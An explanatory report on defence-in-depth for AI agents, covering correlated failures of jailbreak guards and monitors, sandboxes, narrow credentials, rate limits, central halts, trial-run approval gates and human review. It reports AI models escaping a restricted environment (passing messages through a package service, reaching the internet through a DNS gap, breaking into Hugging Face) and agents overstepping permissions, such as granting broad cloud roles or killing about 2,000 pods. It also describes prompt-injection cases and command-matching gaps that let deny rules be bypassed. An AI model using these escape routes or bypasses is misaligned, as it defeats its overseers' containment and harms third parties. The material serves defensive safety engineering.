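The most detailed test of layering is *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, from August 2026. The researchers placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Four of the safeguards judged text or the chatbot's internal activity:

- a guard model trained to classify harmful text
- a filter for improbable text
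- classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity at a middle layer and at an early one

Another safeguard checked for unusual combinations of characters, one added an instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and the last took a vote over answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt.

The researchers measured shared failure in three ways. In the same-behaviour measurement, the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each safeguard, and the researchers check whether the same harmful requests get past both. In the same-input measurement, both safeguards receive an identical prompt. In the assembled-stack measurement, the attacker works against all the safeguards together, as in real use. Results from one measurement do not predict results from the others. For example, two safeguards might both fail on a request for a bomb recipe, but only because the attacker worded it differently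 for each.

Some requests are easier than others whatever safeguard is present, so the researchers needed a control. They attacked the unprotected chatbot in independent runs and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.620 and varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation was between 0.488 and 0.646, so the highest exceeded the control average by only 0.026. None of these pairs could therefore be distinguished from two attacks on the unprotected chatbot.

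The safeguards' failures were still correlated. How easily each request succeeded against the unprotected chatbot accounted for 71% of the average correlation, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. A developer who measured a correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards without controlling for this might wrongly blame their designs.

On 800 attack prompts, four of the seven safeguards almost always left the chatbot's answer unchanged. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer classifier blocked none of the prompts, so their results correlated perfectly with each other and with those of the unprotected chatbot. Testing the unprotected chatbot on the same prompts made this obvious.

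**Assembled stack.** A developer might predict a stack's performance by counting the harmful requests that got past every safeguard separately, and the harmless requests that at least one safeguard refused. Both predictions were too optimistic:

| Measure | Predicted | Assembled stack | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
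| Attack success, all seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven | 60% | 83% | 26% |

The full stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests even though no safeguard had refused any of them on its own. Two of the safeguards change the chatbot's instructions or the prompt, so adding them changes how the rest of the system responds. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model reduced successful attacks from nine to seven in 300 attempts, which could easily be chance, and more than tripled false refusals.

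How well the guard model worked depended on the attacker. Against a search that recombined prewritten sentences, it cut attack success from 74% to 3%. The researchers then used a language model that rewrote its prompts after reading the chatbot's replies, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The guard model cut this attacker's success only from 22% to 19%. A developer who relied on the first result would have had little reason to keep any other safeguard.

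The study's main limits are that it tested only two chatbots, both 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and that its intervals are wide. The 95% interval for a pair's correlation was typically 0.34 wide, enough to hide useful differences between pairs. On the other chatbot, Llama 2, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the control varied from 0.17 to 0.50, so the same-behaviour comparison was uninformative. The researchers also tested single prompts to a chatbot, not an agent's actions.

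A defender of layering can reply that safeguards need not be independent to help. The study's own formula for the gain from adding one supports this:

reduction in attack success = p₁ × [1 − P(new safeguard fails | existing safeguard fails)]

Here p₁ is the share of attacks that get past the existing safeguard. The result is positive whenever the new safeguard stops any attack that the existing one misses. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks and their error correlation is 0.391, 4.5% of attacks get past both, so the new safeguard lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points. If their errors were independent, it would lower the risk by 9 points. The correlation reduces the benefit but isn't a reason to reject the new safeguard, which still stops more than half of the attacks that the existing one misses.

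This reply is right when the inputs stay the same, but an attacker can look for inputs that defeat both safeguards. The researchers attacked four pairs, each as a combined stack, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. The six-safeguard stack improved on its strongest member by about seven percentage points, less than half the predicted gain.

The formula should be more reliable for an agent's honest mistakes than for attacks, provided that the conditional probability comes from an on-policy test. But an agent that revises its action after each block starts to resemble an attacker.

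### Which differences reduce shared misses

Giving monitors different evidence is the best-supported form of redundancy. In Zanolini's main test, attacks fooled both monitors in a pair more often when the two read the same record (a rank correlation of 0.70), while sharing a model family had almost no correlation with joint failures (0.01). The experiment's design partly guaranteed this result, because text planted in an invoice could reach only the monitors that read the invoice. But a developer can build the same separation into a gate. The records have to come from different sources, since two databases that copy the same supplier email count as one.

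Good evidence also supports controlling what text the predictors receive. When Zanolini hid the agent's written justification from all the monitors, notes planted in it caused almost no extra blocks. This shows the benefit of removing a harmful input from every monitor, but not how much a gate gains when one predictor receives the justification and another doesn't. In that arrangement, a claim in the justification could directly influence only one of them.

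The evidence on training data is more mixed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Groups whose models were pretrained separately made more varied errors and were more robust than groups whose models differed only in fine-tuning. But all the models in a group still shared many of the errors that the language model learned to exploit. Training on known misses is more targeted. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, training guards on reworded harmful requests narrowed the performance gap between explicit and less explicit wording, but somewhat reduced performance on harmless text.

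Deliberate differences could in principle do better than independence. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances that methods A and B fail on a given input, then:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative when inputs hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A fails on 20% of destructive commands and no data transfers, while method B does the reverse. If the two kinds are equally common, each method fails 10% of the time, but they never fail together. A developer should therefore choose the second predictor for its performance on the first one's known misses, even if another candidate has a lower overall miss rate.

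There is little evidence so far that adding a predictor with a different training goal lowers the risk. Jev's output is quite unlike a language model's written verdict, but the language models still made nearly all the errors that Jev made confidently. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend designing models like Jev specifically to be right where language models are wrong. They did not build one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

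## Adding limits that do not depend on predicting harm

A limit on what the agent can do still works when every predictor is missing the same rule. For example, the agent's account might not have permission to delete the other team's exports.

Limits that do not depend on predicting harm mostly lower one of two terms in the formula for residual risk. These are f, the share of executed dangerous actions that later safeguards fail to stop, and v, the average severity of the actions they fail to stop. Every such limit has drawbacks, and most can fail for the same reason as the predictor.

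| Limit | Term it lowers | Main cost | How it can fail together with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | f and v | Tasks that need outside access stop | The predictor approves exceptions |
| Narrow credential | f | Some legitimate work fails, and permissions need upkeep | Whoever sets the permissions also lacks the relevant rule |
| Fixed prohibition | N, the dangerous actions left to judge | Blocks legitimate uses too | A reworded command gets past both |
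| Spending or rate limit | v | Slows large legitimate jobs | The predictor may raise the limit |
| Backup | f or v | Storage and time to restore | Nobody notices the loss |
| Delayed execution | f | Waiting | The later check uses the same facts |
| Shutdown | v | Lost work | A similar model has to raise the alarm |

### Sandboxes with exceptions

A sandbox lowers f if nobody can waive it. Auto-review can waive Codex's sandbox by approving actions that cross its boundary. Suppose 50 dangerous actions need something outside the sandbox and the reviewer misses 10% of them. A sandbox without exceptions would stop all 50, but Codex's would let five through. Codex's sandbox raises coverage by sending all 50 to the reviewer, but the reviewer's miss rate still determines how many run. A developer who credited the sandbox with both higher coverage and a low f would count the same protection twice.

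Some of Codex's limits don't depend on the reviewer. OpenAI (2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its own staff. Codex can freely reach websites on an allow list, cannot reach those on a block list, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's cache instead of the live web. Administrators set these limits, and users cannot override them. A persuasive request cannot get past the block list, but the list covers only the sites that somebody thought to add.

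Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, the lists of sites that the agent may read or act on, apply the same idea to browsing. In the full design, the browser can withhold all other sites' content from the model, including unrelated adverts embedded in a page. The agent can send what it has read only to sites where it may act. If a malicious hotel review redirects the agent, the agent still can't open the user's email unless the email site is on a list.

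Ordinary browser software enforces this boundary, but a model helps set it. Parker explains that when the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The critic and its variant may make the same errors, so the critic may approve a harmful action on a site that the variant wrongly admitted. Chrome also allows web addresses written by the model only if they are known and public, because an attacker could otherwise hide private data in an address. That check is deterministic, so it still works when the critic is wrong.

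### Hard denies and fixed prohibitions

Claude Code's "hard deny" rules depend on the classifier to apply them, so they are not hard limits. For instance, the classifier may misclassify a stranger's repository as the company's own and allow an upload that the rule against exfiltration forbids.

Configuration can also weaken these rules. According to Anthropic's guide, an organisation that writes its own hard-deny list without including the defaults loses the built-in exfiltration rule. For the weaker "soft deny" rules, one developer's exception can override the organisation's prohibition.

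Anthropic recommends blocking actions that must never run with the separate list of rules that Claude Code's own software enforces. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, a rule that names a whole tool makes that tool unavailable to the agent, and a narrower rule blocks only the calls that match it.

The weak point of limits on commands is matching, because an agent can carry out the same action with different commands. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" does not catch a push when the agent writes an option between the two words. A ban on one deletion command presumably has the same gap, since a short Python program can delete files too. A ban is harder to evade when the storage system enforces it, because every command that tries to delete a file has to go through that system.

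### Narrow credentials

Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action. If Claude's credentials had not allowed it to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even without auto mode.

The credential has to limit which targets the agent can change, as well as which tools it can use. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's monthly rent payment. An attacker has planted text in the notice telling the agent to redirect another regular payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so permission to "update scheduled payments" allows both. Permission to change only the amount of the rent payment would allow the rent increase and block the redirected payment.

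Ajar measures how much unnecessary power a safeguard leaves open. It offers the safeguard calls that a task doesn't need, including calls the agent never proposed, and computes:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed / total weight of unneeded calls offered

The weights run from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects a third party or moves money. If a safeguard blocks ten unneeded reads but allows one transfer to a stranger, its leakage is 27/37, or 73%, even though it blocked 10 of 11 calls. The weights are judgements, so a developer with real cost figures should use those instead.

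The researchers tested five safeguards, including auto mode, on 97 ordinary tasks. Two of them had almost the same leakage, but the agent's completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one. A tight limit therefore doesn't have to block much useful work if it is based on what the task needs.

### Offline training, rate limits and a central halt

Hard limits fail too. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The environment let them use an internal service for fetching software packages. The models wrote files there to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and also used the service to reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

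On 20 September another agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

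OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containment in sandboxes as the main safeguard during research. According to 日本時事新聞, training now runs without a live internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer beneath it, and a block on internet access around the whole cluster. OpenAI has its strongest models attack these barriers continually, which is a sensible test because earlier models found both gaps before the company did.

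Stopping a run no longer depends on each researcher's program. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the central system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem:

actions before the halt = rate × (time to alert + time to decide + time to stop)

The table applies the September timings to a hypothetical agent that wrongly deletes one file per second. For the faster halt, it assumes that staff decide to stop the run as soon as they acknowledge the alert.

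| Halt | Deletions without a rate limit | Deletions with a limit of 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 2.5 hours after the alert | About 9,700 | 270 |
| Central halt, 35 seconds after the decision | About 940 | 26 |

The rate limit reduces the damage more than the faster halt does, and it works before anybody notices a problem. But a rate limit doesn't help when one command does all the damage. In another incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs), and auto mode flagged the command. If auto mode had missed the command, a cap on how many pods one command may affect would have protected most of them. A spending limit works similarly if it covers the total and not just each payment.

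Someone also has to order a halt. OpenAI relies partly on models to monitor its agents, so if the monitor misreads an action as the predictor did, it may not alert anyone. Stan notes that companies may not control every data centre where a model runs. A developer whose agent runs on another company's model can still revoke the agent's credentials, which stops it from acting on the developer's systems even if the model keeps producing text.

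Isolation is practical during training because nobody is using the model for work yet. When OpenAI's staff start using a model, it gains access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. From then on, OpenAI relies more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

### Recoverable actions

A recoverable deletion moves the files out of sight at once but destroys them only after a delay, so it combines a backup with delayed execution. The delay helps only if somebody discovers the mistake before it ends. If people next need a file after M days on average, with the same chance each day, the share of wrongly deleted files that they miss in time is:

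share noticed = 1 − exp(−retention period / M)

If deleted files are kept for 30 days and the average time until next use is 60 days, people notice 39% of deletions while the files can still be restored. Keeping the files for 90 days raises this to 78%. Old exports are harder to protect this way, because agents tend to delete files that nobody has opened for a long time. The agent's account must also be unable to empty the recycle bin or delete the backups.

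Leaving recovery to the agent works less well. *Shall We Approve?* tested YoloFS, a file system that gives the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. In 102 tasks, a tool secretly damaged a file. The agent undid something in 66 of these tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The summary showed what had changed, but the agent that had run the command still had to recognise the damage. YoloFS also could not undo the disclosure of a password.

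### A trial run before approval

Running a command in a copy of its environment replaces part of the harm prediction with an observation. The approver can see which files the command deletes, but still has to judge whether the user would accept the deletions. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) presents Caper, an approval gate that works this way.

Before running each shell command, Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment without network access. It then runs the command in the container, withholds the output from the agent, and records the program's requests to the operating system. It condenses this record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reads of passwords or keys. A language model receives the report, the user's task, the session so far, and the command. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its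 new state. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

This matters most when a command's effect isn't clear from its text. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to remove build files, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". A file in the project defines what "clean" means, so the same command deletes only the build files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

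The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks with a built-in danger, and on the 102 tasks with hidden damage. Each hidden-damage task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Gate | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
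| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode's classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna here instead of a Claude model, so these are not error rates for the product Anthropic sells. The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because the agent, approver model and surrounding software were the same in both.

The trial run mainly reduced false blocks. Without the trial run's report, Caper's approver let harm through in 17.6% of hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8% of their harmless twins. When it was given a model's prediction of the effects, it let harm through in 3.9% of tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the observed effects, false blocks fell to 1.0% and harm was 7.8%. The last two harm rates differ by only four tasks. Good evidence does not make up for an approver's poor judgement, however. A weaker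 approver also blocked far fewer twins when it had the report, but its harm rate rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The median approval took 3.2 seconds on SABER, about the same as without a report. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. Model fees averaged 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without the report and 0.6 cents with no approver. The agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%) because it declined or paused more often.

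A trial run cannot reveal effects outside the container, which is a serious gap for the March exports because they are in cloud storage. The container has no network access, so the report would show only an attempted connection. The paper suggests sending such traffic to a recorder that returns placeholder answers. The recorder would capture the deletion request but would not show who owns the files. For this command, checking the storage listing would be more useful.

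One sandbox run can also be unrepresentative, because a program may behave differently next week, or detect the sandbox and postpone its damage. An attacker could split a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands, or plant text that reaches the approver through the report. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. The report also doesn't make up for a missing rule. If nobody has stated that billing files are off limits, reporting that obj-dev-billing-4812 will disappear adds nothing that wasn't already in the command.

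### What human review adds

Anthropic published enough figures from its study of 1,053 paid testers to reconstruct how far their refusals overlapped with auto mode's blocks:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers could block commands as well as auto mode, misses would fall from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors were independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. The error correlation is only 0.09, so the testers added little mainly because they approved nearly everything, not because they shared auto mode's mistakes.

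Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The calculation above assumes that people would behave the same way behind an automatic gate. They might pay more attention because they saw fewer prompts, or less because they trusted the gate.

The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad approval. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that people overlook obvious dangers in a stream of routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about how an engineer would review a change to a database she is responsible for.

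Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the study if such reviews are rare and deliberate. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A developer who relies on human review should send people a few important decisions, list the affected targets, and occasionally include known bad ones to measure how many the reviewers catch.

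### One budget, three options

Suppose a team can afford one improvement this year: a second predictor, a narrower credential or recoverable deletion. Each would use up the budget, including the cost of any work it interrupts. The other assumptions are:

- The agent proposes 100 dangerous actions a year, of which 80 are deletions and 20 send data to outsiders.
- The predictor judges 90% of each kind and misses 17% of those it judges.
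- Each harm costs $5,000, and nothing currently reduces it.
- The second predictor judges the same actions as the first and catches half of its misses.
- The credential stops the agent from deleting other people's files, which account for three-quarters of the dangerous deletions.
- With recoverable deletion, people notice 80% of the wrong deletions in time and restore the files for $500 each.

About 25 dangerous actions get through at present, 20 of them deletions.

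| Option | Annual loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $126,500 | None |
| Second predictor | $88,300 | $38,300 |
| Narrower credential | $50,600 | $75,900 |
| Recoverable deletion | $53,600 | $72,900 |

Even a second predictor that caught every miss would save only $76,500, about as much as the credential, because ten of the dangerous actions never reach either predictor. Unlike the credential, the second predictor also catches data transfers, so it would save more if deletions made up less than about 40% of the dangerous actions.

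The numbers for the credential and recoverable deletion are too close to show which is better. The credential is the safer choice because it works whether or not anyone notices the mistake. If the team kept deleted files for 30 days and people needed them after 60 days on average, people would notice only 39% of the losses within the 30 days. Recoverable deletion would then save about $36,000, slightly less than the second predictor.

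Once the credential is in place, recoverable deletion would save a further $18,200 under the original assumptions, and the second predictor would save $15,300. Recoverable deletion would probably save more than that, because the remaining wrong deletions would affect the user's own files, and people are more likely to notice when those disappear.
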